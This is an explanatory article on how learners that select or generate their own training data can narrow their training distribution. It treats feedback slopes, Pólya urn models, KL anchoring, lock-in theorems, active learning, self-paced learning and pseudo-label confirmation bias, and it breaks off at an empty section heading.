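# How systems that choose their own training data shape their distribution

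## What it means for a learner to choose its training data

A learner chooses its training data when its current state helps determine what it trains on next. The term does not imply intention. In the textbook arrangement, people gather the examples before training, so nothing the system learns affects what it learns from next. Many systems instead influence their own data. Some pick examples from a larger store based on the errors they currently make, some act and record only the results of their actions, and some train on text they have written. Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer (2024), in *Reciprocal Learning*, showed that several established methods of this kind fit a single description, in which the model changes in response to the data and the data change in response to the model.

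Suppose a text-prediction system receives a steady supply of documents, half recipes and half contracts, and can train on only half of them. A rule ranks the documents by how well the system already predicts them and keeps the top half. Recipes are formulaic, so the system predicts them slightly better from the start, and the rule keeps more of them. Training on recipes then improves the system's predictions of recipes more than its predictions of contracts, so contracts fall in the ranking. After enough rounds, the rule may keep only recipes, even though half of the incoming documents are still contracts. How far this process goes depends on quantities that a builder can estimate beforehand.

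*DAiSy* (2026), a paper on selecting text while a language model trains, ran an experiment close to this, using a rule that keeps the text most similar to a chosen target set. The incoming text was balanced between languages, but 48.0% of what the rule selected was Portuguese, and in one setting the share of Chinese fell to 0.1%. The model improved smoothly in Portuguese and got much worse in the other languages. The paper attributes the skew to the variety of the material and a weak embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers so that a program can measure similarity. The rule compared documents with an outside target rather than with what the model had already learned, so this severe skew arose without the feedback that occurs with the recipes.

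The *training distribution* is how often each kind of example appears in what a learner trains on. The *selection rule* is whatever decides which available or possible examples come next. It may be a ranking formula, a person, or a side effect of where a robot drove. The *support* of a distribution is the set of examples with nonzero probability. When the selection rule stops taking contracts altogether, they leave the support of the training distribution but remain in the support of the supply.

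A distribution can become much narrower without losing any support. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) illustrates biased sampling with a bell curve whose variance σ² shrinks to λσ², where λ lies between 0 and 1. The curve becomes more peaked, but every value keeps some probability unless λ = 0, when the support collapses to a point. In practice, narrowing can have almost the same effect as losing support. If an example has a probability of one in a billion, a sample of a million will miss it about 999 times in 1,000.

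Whether a selection rule is deterministic or randomised also affects which examples it can choose. Rodemann and colleagues write c(x, θ) for the score that a rule gives to example x when the model has parameters θ. A deterministic rule takes the example with the highest score. A randomised rule can draw each example with probability proportional to e raised to the power c(x, θ), which is never zero for a finite score, so every example stays in the support. Rodemann and colleagues describe the loop as Pₜ = f(θₜ₋₁, Pₜ₋₁, nₜ₋₁), so the training distribution at step t depends on the previous model, the previous distribution and the number of examples so far.

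### Some terms from machine learning

A *language model* is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing a token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

*Loss* measures how wrong a prediction was. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Papers on data selection often quote *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so low perplexity means the model predicted the text well. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training distribution. A kind of text that makes up 90% of that distribution therefore has most of the influence on the parameters, and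 a kind that is absent from it has none.

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of web pages, books and articles, which gives it general abilities. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. This dataset contains thousands to millions of labelled examples, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

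In *reinforcement learning*, a system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what followed. Training shifts the agent towards actions with a larger expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. When the agent is a language model, the action is typically writing an answer, and the reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model trained to predict human ratings.

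### Picking, acting and generating

In the simplest case, somebody else supplies a pool of examples and the learner picks from it. *Active learning* is the oldest version. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a learner that chooses unlabelled examples and sends them to an oracle, such as a human annotator, for labels. The learner never sees examples outside the pool or the labels of examples it passed over, but those examples stay in the pool, and a different selection rule can choose them later. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that when examples arrive in a stream, a learner that doesn't request an example's label cannot return to that example.

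Choosing data is also different from reordering it. *Curriculum learning* presents a fixed set of labelled examples in a helpful order, often from easy to hard. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), this leaves the composition of the set unchanged, whereas active learning deliberately shifts it towards examples at the limits of what the model can currently do. Reordering alone doesn't narrow the data over the full run, though the data may be narrow at any given moment.

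When a learner acts, its action determines which part of the environment its data comes from. It never sees what would have followed from an action it did not take. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, warn that because reinforcement-learning agents train on their own experience, behaviour that is better only than similar alternatives can reinforce itself and keep the agent from finding anything better. A learner in a fixed simulator also cannot encounter situations the simulator cannot represent, however much it explores.

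The same thing happens in commercial software. A shop's recommendation system learns from clicks on the products it displayed, and it gets no clicks on the rest. In a 2015 paper on the maintenance costs of machine learning, Sculley, Holt and colleagues used the term "direct feedback loop" for a model influencing the selection of its own future training data. They also described hidden feedback loops, in which two separate systems influence each other through the world. Both kinds are harder to audit than selection from a pool, where the builder can compare the examples the rule took with those it left, because there is no record of the observations the system failed to make.

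A learner that generates its own examples will in practice never see one to which its current version gives negligible probability, and it gets no new fact about the world unless a prompt, a tool or a checker brings one in. Few systems work without any such outside input. A model that trains on its own solutions to mathematics problems, for example, usually has questions written by people and an answer key, and supplies only the reasoning itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods by which models improve with little human supervision, divides data sources along similar lines, into static curation, environment interaction and synthetic generation, and reports that the strongest training pipelines combine all three. When a system combines sources, it helps to identify who supplied each part of the data, because a wide variety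 of questions does not guarantee a wide variety of answers.

### Narrowing of inputs, outputs and abilities

When people say that a system has narrowed, they may mean that its training data have become less varied, that its outputs have become less varied, or that it can do fewer things. These changes often happen together, but they don't have to, and a measurement of one is weak evidence about another.

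*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the training data narrowed but scores rose. The researchers gave models that handle both images and text 7,980 mathematical problems with known answers, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. In each round, the model wrote several solutions to every problem, a filter kept those that reached the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on what remained. Of the solutions that passed the filter, 51.1% were for the easiest level and almost none were for the hardest. Yet after five rounds, with eight solutions per problem, one model's average score over three tests had risen from 31.18 to 40.98. A builder who saw only the difficulty counts would have predicted a decline. An average can hide a loss on the hardest problems,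 however, and the narrowing did limit the gain: when the researchers repeated the rarer solutions until every solved problem counted equally, the average reached 42.78.

A model's outputs can become less varied even when its training inputs stay the same. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may use the same questions throughout, yet the model can end up with only one way of solving each, even though it solves as many as before. Yang and colleagues cite work in which retraining a model on its own material improved its mathematics and coding but reduced its diversity and made it worse at unfamiliar kinds of problem. The loss of variety may therefore do harm that the test at hand doesn't show.

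When a rule selects a learner's training data from a larger pool, the variety of the pool is a poor guide to how varied the learner's outputs will be. *DIVE* (2025), which studied models that train repeatedly on their own preferred answers, found in preliminary experiments that the diversity of the selected examples significantly affected how varied the models' outputs were after training, while the diversity of the whole pool did not. Selecting for diversity alone sometimes made the models less accurate, apparently because it let in odd, low-quality answers.

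A model can lose abilities even when its current training data are as varied as before. Fine-tuning on a broad new dataset may erase skills the model learned from an earlier one, because the updates overwrite parameters those skills depended on. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The training distribution has shifted without narrowing, so a measure of its variety would not reveal the problem.

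### Familiar, easy and easily learned

"It prefers what it already knows" can describe at least three selection rules. An example is *familiar* if the learner has often seen it or things very like it. It is *easy* if the learner's current loss on it is low. It is *easily learned* if that loss falls fast with practice. The invented figures below, with loss measured per character, show how these can differ.

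| Kind of text | Times seen | Loss now | Loss after more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random licence keys | 50,000 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Legal boilerplate | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Counting drills in a new notation | 50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The licence keys use 32 equally likely characters, so however familiar a model becomes with them, its average loss per character on new keys cannot fall below the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.47.

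A rule with a *familiarity preference* selects the licence keys, and each key it selects makes licence keys more familiar. (Even a self-organising map, a small grid of artificial neurons in which neighbours come to respond to similar inputs, can have this preference.) A rule that favours low loss selects the boilerplate and keeps selecting it, since practice does not make boilerplate harder. A rule that follows *learning progress*, the speed at which error is falling, selects the counting drills until the loss levels off near 0.50, then switches to other text. This rule cannot detect progress on a kind of text it never samples, because progress shows up only after some training on that kind.

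In real collections, properties such as being easy and being easily learned overlap, so it is hard to tell from results alone which one a rule selected for. In *Preference Curriculum* (2025), texts at the low end of the paper's sorting measure had lower perplexity, and training on such texts also made loss fall quickly early on.

Whether an example counts as "easy" also depends on which model's loss is used. *Data Whisperer* (2025) found that the 1% of examples its method chose had lower perplexity than the full set on all three datasets it examined, but it measured perplexity with a separate commercial model, GPT-4o mini. Text that is easy for one model may be hard for the model in training, so the result shows that the method tends to choose text that is predictable in general, but not that it tends to choose text the learner had already mastered.

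Preferring hard examples to easy ones does not prevent narrowing either. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that selection by difficulty often picks redundant examples from a limited part of the data. *NADS* (2026) found a similar fault in a rule that ranked examples by perplexity, which concentrated its selections in regions where many texts have similar meanings. Scoring each example separately does not show whether one example repeats another.

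### How far selection now runs by itself

For most of the history of language models, people wrote the rules for selecting training data, such as dropping duplicates, very short pages, and blocked websites. Yang and colleagues trace a shift from these fixed filters to scores that a model computes, either once before training or repeatedly during it. The next stage is what they call adaptive selection, in which the selector itself learns. They describe an adaptive selector in terms of three components.

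The *selection unit* is the smallest item that the selector can choose or reject, and designers fix it before training. It may be a single document or question, or a group such as a data source, a band of difficulty or a cluster of similar texts. A selector that works on whole sources can take little or no data from a source, but it cannot remove one topic from that source and keep the rest.

The *selection loop* has two stages. The system first estimates how useful each unit would be to the model in its current state, and the selector then changes how often it samples each unit. MATES, for example, trains a small auxiliary model to predict how much each document would help on a reference task, and keeps retraining it as the main model changes. DynamixSFT adjusts the proportions of several instruction datasets but ties the mixture to its original proportions so that coverage does not drift.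 This is a form of *anchoring*, which means tying each update to a fixed distribution outside the loop.

*Coupling* describes whether the main model's progress feeds back into the selector. In a coupled design, this happens repeatedly during training. In a decoupled design, the selector finishes its work before the main model starts training. Of the fifteen adaptive methods the survey tabulates, ten are coupled and five are decoupled. Coupling is probably the first thing to check when assessing the risk of narrowing, because a decoupled selector can be badly skewed from the start, but its skew cannot grow in response to the main model.

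All the adaptive methods surveyed use a selector separate from the model that learns, and Yang and colleagues found none in which the main model curates its own training data unaided. *AutoData* (2026) uses a language-model agent, also separate from the model that learns, to write selection programs. The system tests each program by training a small stand-in model on the chosen data, and the agent uses the resulting scores to propose the next program.

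The survey's finding covers only learned selectors that work on data already acquired. Yang and colleagues deal separately with loops in which a model writes answers, receives a score and trains on the result. In those loops, the model's own behaviour shapes the training distribution directly, and no separate selector is needed. Automation also varies with the stage of training. At the scale of the first, general training run, filters that need little compute and one-off scores still suit developers best. Repeated and adaptive selection is more practical afterwards, when the datasets are smaller and feedback is richer. In the designs described here, people still fix the unit of selection, the usefulness signal, and the reference task or validation set used to judge usefulness. A kind of example that has no bearing on that reference can therefore disappear without worsening any of the selector's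 metrics.

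## Predicting whether a selection rule narrows or widens the data

When a system keeps the half of its incoming text it predicts best, recipes may crowd out contracts, depending on how a source's share of one round's training data affects its share of the next. A builder can check this before a long training run by writing down each source's current share, finding what mix the selection rule would choose after the model had trained on those shares, and repeating this for a few other mixes. The data will narrow if a source that starts slightly ahead comes out further ahead, and the mix will drift back towards balance if that lead shrinks.

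Suppose the data come from two sources. Let x be the share of one source and f(x) the share that the rule gives it in the next round. The shares stop changing where f(x) = x, but this balance lasts only if small departures from it shrink, which depends on the slope of f at that point. If a source is two percentage points above its balanced share, it will be three points above it a round later with a slope of 1.5, but only one point above it with a slope of 0.5. A slope below −1 is also unstable if each round's data replace the last, because the rule favours the rarer source so strongly that it becomes the more common one, by a wider margin each round.

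To estimate the slope, a builder can train two small copies of the model, one on a 55:45 mix of the two sources and one on a 45:55 mix, and run the selection rule with each. If the rule picks 56% from the first source with the first copy and 44% with the second, the slope near an even split is 0.12 / 0.10, or 1.2.

For the recipes and contracts, the slope depends on how much the two sources' losses overlap. Suppose each source's losses follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and half the supply is recipes. Keeping the best-predicted half then gives a slope above 1 if a ten-point rise in the recipes' share of training widens the gap between the two average losses by more than about half a standard deviation. If the gap widens by less, the mix settles, with more recipes than contracts if recipes were easier from the start.

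Mathematicians have studied this kind of feedback with urns. In the original version, published in 1923, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so each colour's chance of growing equals its share of the urn. In later versions, a colour with share x is drawn with probability f(x). *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share can settle where f(x) passes from above x to below it as x increases. It has zero probability of settling where f(x) passes from below x to above it, provided the draws remain random enough to push it off that point. For smooth functions, *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) states the condition for settling equivalently as f(x) = x with a slope of at most 1.

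A rule can fail this test without explicitly favouring the leader. One of Pemantle's examples draws three balls and adds one of the majority colour. Here f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, whose slope is 1.5 at an even split. If a data-selection system worked this way and replaced its data each round, a source with 55% of the data would reach 57.5% after one round and 98% after seven.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) applied urn theory to software that directs police patrols, where past deployments affect which crimes enter the records. The paper showed formally and in experiments why existing methods fail, and proposed corrections that work without access to a system's internals. It suggested that software that predicts reoffending might have a similar problem, since courts learn whether a prisoner reoffends only if the prisoner is released.

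### When a lead feeds itself

Feedback is easier to follow in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of one source's share divided by the other's. The log-odds are 0 at an even split, 0.20 at 55:45 and 2.20 at 90:10. If each round multiplies the log-odds by a constant a, a source with a 55% share grows to about 78% after 10 rounds and 96% after 15 when a = 1.2. When a = 0.8, its share falls to about 50.5% after 10 rounds. When a = 1, the log-odds stay the same on average, although chance can still shift the shares.

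Multiplying the log-odds by a is the same as choosing each source in proportion to its share raised to the power a, so f(x) = xᵃ / (xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ). Its slope at an even split is a. Pemantle describes how the economist W. Brian Arthur used this rule to explain why one of two equally good technologies can take over a market. He also describes a model of nerve cells in which a cell's chance of growing is proportional to its length raised to a power. If the power is above 1, eventually only one cell keeps growing. If it is exactly 1, the ratios between lengths settle at random values, and if it is below 1, the ratios approach 1:1.

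The same dividing line applies with more sources. *Positive reinforced generalized time-dependent Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2022) cites proofs that one source takes over when the power is above 1. It also cites proofs that any number of sources approach equal shares when feedback is strictly concave (each extra unit of share brings less extra reinforcement) and additions are balanced across sources. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes hierarchical states close to the dividing line, between an even split and a monopoly.

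For a builder, the number of rounds matters as much as whether the multiplier is above or below 1. The leader reaches 78% in 10 rounds with a = 1.2 but needs about 92 rounds with a = 1.02. Keeping old data also slows the process. If the 55:45 data stay in the training set and ten batches of the same size are added, each chosen with a = 1.2 from the mix so far, the leader's share of the whole set is only about 57%. Near an even split, its lead then doubles each time the total amount of data grows 32-fold. Keeping old data doesn't change the resting points or make an unstable balance stable.

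### When one source has a steady advantage

A source can also gain share for reasons unrelated to its current share. For example, a program that scores answers may give higher scores to a certain style. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives an equation that covers this case. It models systems that generate candidate discoveries, such as proofs or molecules, check them, keep those that pass, and retrain on them.

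In their model, retraining balances three aims: higher scores, a small change from the current distribution Qₜ, and closeness to a fixed base distribution B, which could be that of the original model. The new distribution Q is the one that maximises

η E_Q[sₜ] − KL(Q‖Qₜ) − λ KL(Q‖B).

Here sₜ(x) is the score of example x, E_Q[sₜ] is the average score under Q, η is the strength of reinforcement, and λ is the strength of anchoring. KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the sum over x of Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when Q gives any probability to an example that has zero probability under P.

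To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each Q(x), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives

(1 + λ) ln Q(x) = ln Qₜ(x) + λ ln B(x) + η sₜ(x) + constant.

Dividing by 1 + λ and taking exponentials produces the retraining equation:

Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x)^ρ · B(x)^(1−ρ) · exp(γ sₜ(x)) / Zₜ,

where ρ = 1/(1 + λ), γ = η/(1 + λ), and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two sources, Zₜ cancels and the log-odds ℓ follow

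ℓₜ₊₁ = ρ ℓₜ + (1 − ρ) ℓ_B + γ Δₜ,

where ℓ_B is the log-odds in the base and Δₜ is the first source's score advantage.

Without anchoring (λ = 0), each round adds ηΔ to the log-odds. With anchoring and a constant advantage, the log-odds converge to ℓ_B + ηΔ/λ. The following table shows the favoured source's share when the starting data and the base are both split equally between the two sources and ηΔ = 0.2.

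| Anchoring strength λ | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% | approaches 100% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 85% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 73% | 73% |

Anchoring at 0.1 therefore holds the favoured source at the share it would have reached after 10 rounds without an anchor. It also preserves any imbalance already in the base. If the base were 80:20 in favour of the same source, that source would settle at about 97%.

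The equation without an anchor is much older than language models. *Replicator dynamics* in evolutionary biology have the same form, with types of organism growing in proportion to their fitness. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) showed that Bayesian learning does too. It also notes that selection without a source of new variation moves a population towards the fittest types and reduces its diversity. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes an equivalent effect in which the probability of a model's top-scoring outputs grows exponentially relative to the rest when people repeatedly choose outputs by one measure of quality.

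The anchored version also has precedents, including the algorithm in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which multiplies powers of the current and reference distributions in this way before adjusting for estimated reward.

### What the lock-in and anchoring theorems guarantee

The lock-in theorem of Avestimehr and colleagues applies to retraining with no anchor. Suppose the system has accepted one candidate, i, and has not yet found another valid one, k. Both start with nonzero probability, and i scores at least Δ higher than k in every round until the system finds k. Then the probability of k relative to i is multiplied by at most exp(−ηΔ) each round. The expected number of times the system generates k over all future rounds is therefore finite, and there is a positive chance that it never generates k.

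The proof also gives a lower bound on the chance that k never appears. If k starts out one hundredth as likely as i, ηΔ is 0.2, and the system generates ten candidates per round, that chance is at least 58%. With a hundred candidates per round, the bound drops to about 0.4%, so generating many candidates early, before k becomes too rare, makes a large difference. The theorem requires the score gap to persist, so k can recover if the system's scores begin to favour unexplored candidates.

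With an anchor, the guarantee is different. The assumptions are that the starting distribution and the base have the same support, that the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds some number L, and that the starting distribution is not infinitely distorted relative to the base. C₀ measures this initial distortion as the difference between the largest and smallest values of ln(Q₀/B), where Q₀ is the starting distribution. Then in every round,

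e^(−C) B(x) ≤ Qₜ(x) ≤ e^C B(x), where C = max{C₀, ηL/λ}.

The proof bounds the spread of ln(Qₜ/B). Each round multiplies the spread by ρ, which is less than 1, and adds at most γL, so the spread can't exceed C. Since both distributions sum to 1, the log-ratio is at or below zero for some examples and at or above zero for others. All its values therefore lie between −C and C.

Every example in the base therefore keeps some probability, but the guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially as C grows, so it can be tiny. In the earlier case with λ = 0.1 and an even base, C = 2, and the theorem guarantees the weaker source at least 6.8%, though it settles at about 12%. Under the same conditions, a kind of example that makes up one in a thousand of the base could fall to about one in 7,400. If ηL/λ were 20, the guarantee for a source with half the base would be about one in a billion.

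Two papers appear to disagree about whether anchoring a model to its base with a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base gives every option some probability, so does the best distribution under the penalty. It concludes that the penalty prevents "mode collapse", in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few options. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The proof is correct, but the probability it guarantees can be so small that the second paper gives better practical advice.

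The theorem doesn't guarantee that the mix will return to the base either. Suppose the scoring favors familiar sources, so that a source's score advantage is c times its log-odds. With an even base, each round multiplies the log-odds by (1 + ηc)/(1 + λ), so a small lead still grows if λ is less than ηc. If ηc = 0.2, the multiplier is about 1.09 with an anchor strength of λ = 0.1 and about 0.92 with λ = 0.3. With the weaker anchor and bounded scores, the mix will move to one side and stop there.

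The base also has to stay fixed. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024) describes a related method from decision-making research that updates the anchor during training. In the NOVA equation, if a builder reset the base to the current distribution before every round, there would be no lasting anchor and the log-odds would rise indefinitely. With ηΔ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, they would rise by 0.18 per round, compared with 0.20 with no anchor at all.

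### Why anchoring can't restore missing data

The NOVA equation multiplies the current probability by the base probability, each raised to a power. If either is zero, the result is zero. An example that has disappeared from the current distribution therefore won't come back, even if it is common in the base, and the base can't supply an example it lacks. Avestimehr and colleagues state a more general corollary, that a system can never discover anything outside its initial support if retraining adds nothing to that support. Their guarantee that an anchored system will eventually find every valid candidate assumes that the base includes all of them, the number of candidates is finite, the checker accepts valid candidates often enough and never accepts invalid ones, and the system doesn't lose what it has found.

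Neural networks usually give every possible text a probability slightly above zero, so this limit rarely applies literally. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest considering *effective support* instead, meaning whatever a system has a realistic chance of generating with its available computing power.

The limit comes from measuring distance with KL divergence. The method in *Configurable Mirror Descent* uses squared differences, which average the two distributions by addition, so an output with a probability of 0% in one and 50% in the other gets a nonzero probability. Adding real examples from outside the loop to the training data has the same advantage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies retraining on selected outputs, both alone and mixed with reference samples. With selected outputs alone, average reward rises, but the variance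 of the reward falls to zero.

### Random data and transfer between sources

Suppose 10% of each round's data comes evenly from both sources, regardless of the selection rule. Each source then makes up at least 5% of every round's training data, even if it was absent from the round before.

This floor doesn't necessarily restore balance. If the rule selects the other 90% with a = 1.2, the slope at an even split is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so a small lead still grows until the leading source holds about 85% of the data. The slope falls below 1, and the sources return to an even split, only if random data makes up more than a sixth of the total. The floor also shrinks as the number of sources grows. With a hundred sources, the same 10% guarantees each of them only 0.1%. Kinds of examples that the random sample doesn't cover have no guaranteed share.

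Learning one source may also help with the other. Practice in Spanish, for example, makes Portuguese more predictable. If each unit of exposure to one source adds half a unit of familiarity with the other, a 55:45 lead in exposure becomes a 77.5:72.5 lead in familiarity (55 + 22.5 to 45 + 27.5). A rule that chose sources in proportion to familiarity would then give the leader 51.7% of the next round.

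More generally, if a fraction τ of the learning transfers, this transfer multiplies the log-odds by (1 − τ)/(1 + τ) near an even split. When half transfers, this factor is one third, so the selection rule would need a multiplier above 3 to make the lead grow. For a rule with a = 1.2, transfer of about 9% cancels the feedback. This may be why some systems with a clear familiarity preference hardly narrow at all. Transfer helps much less with a rule that compares whole sources and takes only the most familiar one, since a source that leads by only 51.7 to 48.3 then supplies all the selected data.

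In urn models, a small amount of transfer can have a large effect over a long run. In a version studied by Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and some of the other. Pemantle notes that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and just one of the other, the shares eventually become equal. This result depends on drawing colours in proportion to their current shares and on transfer being the same in both directions.

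When transfer is uneven, the urn no longer settles at an even split. If each unit of source A adds 0.5 to familiarity with source B, but each unit of B adds only 0.1 to familiarity with A, B ends up with about 69% of the familiarity. If A adds to familiarity with B but B adds nothing to familiarity with A, A's share slowly falls to zero, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of draws. Predicting the split therefore requires measuring transfer separately in each direction.

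### What decides the outcome, and what the models leave out

Near an even split, the equation ℓₜ₊₁ = aℓₜ + b describes both a multiplying lead and a steady advantage, where ℓₜ is the lead at round t. The multiplier a combines the selection rule's response to familiarity, any transfer and any anchoring. The constant b covers advantages that don't depend on the current shares, including any imbalance in the base. To predict how the lead will change, a builder needs estimates of a and b, the number of rounds, and the amount of data from outside the loop.

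If a is between 0 and 1, the log-odds settle at b/(1 − a). A constant advantage of b = 0.1 gives a source a 55% share when a = 0.5, but an 88% share when a = 0.95, so a stable system can still have very lopsided data. If a is greater than 1, the starting shares can matter more than which source is better. With a = 1.2, a source with a constant advantage of b = 0.05 per round will still disappear if its share starts below about 44%. Pemantle reports that an inferior technology can likewise win in Arthur's market model.

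These calculations treat a and b as constants, but they rarely stay constant for long. A source's score advantage may vanish once the model has learned what it can from that source, and the supply may change. A builder should measure the slope again during training, particularly after a large shift in the mix. With three or more sources, the shares may also behave in ways that a two-source model cannot reproduce. Pemantle notes that some systems of this general kind cycle and never settle.

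The equations also describe changes in a distribution without modelling how a neural network produces them, which Avestimehr and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Training a network can affect variety differently from the equations, even among equally good answers. In the replicator equation, two options tied for best keep the same ratio to each other. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analysed ordinary gradient training for a model that turns numerical scores into probabilities, and found that it follows a distorted version of the equation in which those ratios can change. Whether one of the equally good options eventually disappears remains an open question.

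The equations also don't account for mistakes by the checker, which can give invalid examples an advantage. They don't measure changes within a source either. The data could stay half recipes and half contracts while the recipes narrowed to variations on a single cake, so the choice of what to count as a source determines which kinds of narrowing the calculation can detect.

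## Choosing examples from an existing pool

Most rules for choosing from a pool favour examples with low error, high uncertainty, or fast learning progress, or spread their choices evenly across the kinds of example in it.

An example pool contains yes-or-no questions on three topics, in equal numbers. A third ask whether a multiplication is correct, a third whether a word obeys the spelling rules of an invented language, and a third whether a numbered coin toss landed heads. The model has mastered multiplication, with a loss of 0.02 on new questions. It is guessing on the other two topics, so its loss on each is about 0.69. After n spelling questions, the spelling loss is 0.05 + 0.64e^(−n/1000), but practice doesn't lower the loss on new coin tosses. Learning doesn't transfer between topics, and the model's uncertainty matches its actual loss. Each rule picks 3,000 questions in batches of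 100, and the learning-progress rule spreads a tenth of its picks evenly across the topics so that it can measure progress on all of them.

| Rule | First picks | Later picks | Final spelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error first | Multiplication | Multiplication | 0.69 |
| High uncertainty first | Spelling and coin tosses | Coin tosses | 0.66 |
| Greatest learning progress | Spelling, after a trial of each topic | Spelling, until progress is too small to measure | 0.09 |
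| Even coverage | All three equally | All three equally | 0.29 |

The high-uncertainty rule splits its first batch between spelling and coin tosses because the model is guessing at both. Training on the 50 spelling questions in that batch makes the model slightly less uncertain about spelling than about coin tosses, so the rule selects only coin tosses from then on. Without coin tosses in the pool, it would have selected only spelling questions and reduced the loss to 0.08. The even-coverage rule makes two thirds of its selections from topics where more examples are unnecessary or can't help, but it keeps selecting spelling questions throughout.

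Choosing the examples a model is most uncertain about tends to spread the choices across topics, because training on a topic makes the model less uncertain about it and so lowers its rank. This doesn't happen for topics where training leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

### Easy examples first, with a rising threshold

Selecting easy examples can help early in training if the preference doesn't last. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, studied models with hidden quantities, such as the position of a car in a photograph labelled only "car". Training such a model can settle on a poor solution, and they argued that it should start with easy examples. Their method chooses the examples and fits the parameters w together, by minimising

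r(w) + Σᵢ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − (1/K) Σᵢ vᵢ.

Here fᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, and r(w) is a regularisation term, which typically penalises extreme parameters. The variable vᵢ is 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Including an example adds fᵢ(w) − 1/K to the total, so the total is smallest when the training set contains exactly the examples with a loss below 1/K.

Kumar and colleagues set the first threshold so that more than half of the examples passed. They divided K by 1.3 each round, which raised the threshold by 30%. They continued until every example was included, so the last rounds were ordinary training on all the data. An example whose loss stays at ten times the initial threshold enters after nine rounds, and one whose loss stays at a hundred times that threshold enters after 18.

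In an experiment on DNA sequences, self-paced learning's test error was within about 0.6 percentage points of the standard algorithm's for four of five proteins. For the fifth, where the standard algorithm got stuck, self-paced learning reduced the error from 35.4% to 30.8%. It was slower, taking 1,287 seconds on average against the standard algorithm's 824.

Training only on examples whose loss is below a fixed threshold can exclude some examples permanently. Suppose a model predicts a single number for a dataset of 90 zeros and 10 tens, with squared error as its loss. Trained on all the data, the model predicts 1, and its loss is 1 on the zeros and 81 on the tens. With a threshold of 25, the tens drop out and the prediction moves to 0. The loss on the tens is now 100, so they stay out. If the threshold instead rises by 30% a round, it passes 100 after six rounds, the tens return, and the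 prediction goes back to 1.

Substituting the best vᵢ into the objective shows that, with a fixed threshold, the model minimises r(w) + Σᵢ min(fᵢ(w), 1/K), apart from a constant. Examples with losses above 1/K therefore have no influence on the parameters. *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (2015) proved that self-paced learning implicitly optimises an objective with a loss of this general shape. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) treats the result as evidence that the method is robust. Ignoring the tens helps if they are typing errors, but it does harm if they are the only examples of a rare kind. The survey lists how to adjust the threshold as a remaining issue.

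### When the model supplies the labels

Low loss is a less reliable guide when the labels also come from the model. In *self-training*, a model guesses labels for unlabelled examples and trains on its confident guesses, called *pseudo-labels*. With human labels, a confident mistake has a high loss, so a self-paced rule leaves it until later. In self-training, the guess is also the label, so a guess made with 95% confidence has a loss of about 0.05 whether or not it is right.

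Even mostly accurate guesses can add many errors. If 95% of the confident guesses are right, 10,000 pseudo-labels include 500 wrong ones. A project that started with 100 human labels would then have five wrong labels for every human one, and the wrong labels may well repeat the same mistake.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that a simple form of self-training on images overfits to its own incorrect labels, an effect known as *confirmation bias*. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reduced this effect. So did guaranteeing a minimum number of human-labelled images in every training batch, which is a form of anchoring because the loop cannot overwrite those labels. With both changes, self-training matched or beat the best methods of the time on several standard image collections.

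Confirmation bias gets worse with fewer human labels, according to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022). In the same paper, more accurate pseudo-labels early in training improved the final model. A team that can check only some pseudo-labels should therefore check the earliest ones.

### A cluster that active learning never queries

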